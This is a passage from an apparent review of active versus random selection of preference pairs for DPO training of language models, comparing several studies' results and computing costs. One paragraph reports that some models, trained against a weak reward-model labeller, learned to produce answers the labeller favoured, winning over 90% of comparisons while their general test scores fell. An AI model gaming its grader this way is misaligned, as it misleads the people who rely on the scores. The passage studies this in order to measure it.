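| CoAct's selection alone | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| An older selection rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| Full CoAct method | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

CoAct's selection alone added 1.8 points on school maths and nothing on competition maths, so most of the full method's lead on those two tests comes from the additional training data. The selection added 3.9 points in physics, but that test had only 156 problems, so the difference is about six answers. The older rule, which combines varied answers with uncertainty about which reply is better, scored higher than CoAct's selection on all three tests.

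The choice of questions mattered less when a stronger starting model had little left to learn. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 88% of the school maths problems before training, and after four rounds all the methods were within 1.3 points of one another. On physics, where the model started at 36%, the older rule still beat random selection by 52.5% to 44.1%.

### When random pairs do as well

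Random selection held up best in Oh, Lee and colleagues' *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). They trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions. The models wrote new replies throughout training and learned from them by DPO. Three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 labelled the replies in different runs.

The selection rule first picks the requests for which the model's replies are least predictable. From these, it picks the pairs of replies that differ most in DPO's implicit reward. With the Qwen3 model, the rule had no statistically significant advantage over random selection under any labeller, and it did worse than random when GPT-5-mini gave the labels. Random selection also remained competitive when the experiments used the largest model and the strongest GPT-5 labellers.

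Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that replies from the current model are already relevant to what it needs to learn, so even a random pair is useful. The second is that a modern language model has learned so much from ordinary text that it needs only small adjustments. The first reason fits the DeepMind result, in which online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training.

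Selection did prevent some failures. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its scores on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with one labeller and 12.4 with another. The results varied widely between runs, with a few collapsing and others unharmed. With selected pairs, the average change was less than half a point. The gaps between random and selected pairs were much smaller for the stronger models.

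The study also shows that a win rate can mislead. When the labeller was a weak reward model, some language models learned to produce answers the labeller preferred and won over 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, while their scores on general tests fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues measured success only by the win rate under the same labeller that made the training choices. Their labeller was much stronger, so this failure is less likely, but their test could not have detected it.

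Several differences could explain why selection helps in some of these studies and not in others:

- **How much there is to gain.** With a strong reward model as labeller, the Qwen3 model in the study by Oh and colleagues won only 50% to 60% of comparisons after training. If neither method improves the model much, they can't differ much either.
- **How varied the replies are.** Melikidze and colleagues chose from 30 different models, including very weak ones, so a good rule could find large differences that a random pair often misses. Replies from a single model are more alike.
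- **How the program measures uncertainty.** Asghari and colleagues trained an ensemble for the purpose. Oh and colleagues relied on the language model's own probabilities, which can be spread out simply because a request has many good answers.
- **What the rule looks for.** Oh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both credit their version of the older rule to the same 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues. But the first group picked the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, and the second group picked those with the smallest.

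None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge both limits. Their result is good evidence that uncertainty rules don't always save labels, but weak evidence against ensembles or rules that choose varied questions.

### What selection costs in computing

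Selection needs candidates to choose from, and a language model has to write them. Random selection needs only two replies per judged pair.

| Study | Who judged the pairs | Chosen pairs against random ones | Replies written for each judged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model | Better, by an unstated amount | 16, plus others used only for training |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Better with the two new rules, worse or level with older ones | 30 |
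| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | People, in an existing dataset | Better | None, since the replies already existed |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Better in physics, little or no gain in maths | About 45 in maths |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | No better, but fewer collapses in the weakest model | Several |

The figure of 45 answers per pair comes from Xu and colleagues, who selected 300 pairs from eight answers to each of 1,675 problems. Most of the studies don't report how long selection took, but Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The 16 replies in the DeepMind study add less computation, because the online procedure with random pairs also generates them and uses them for training. Choosing the pair adds only the small output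 networks.

Choosing pairs carefully makes most sense when the labels come from people, especially experts whose time is expensive. Suppose the computing for a batch of 64 pairs takes 1 minute with random selection and 20 minutes with a selection rule. If one person judges each pair in a minute, a batch takes 65 minutes with random selection and 84 with the rule, so the rule saves time if it needs at least 23% fewer batches. If a language model judges each pair in a second, a batch takes about 2 minutes with random selection and 21 with the rule, so the rule saves time only if it needs about 90% fewer batches.
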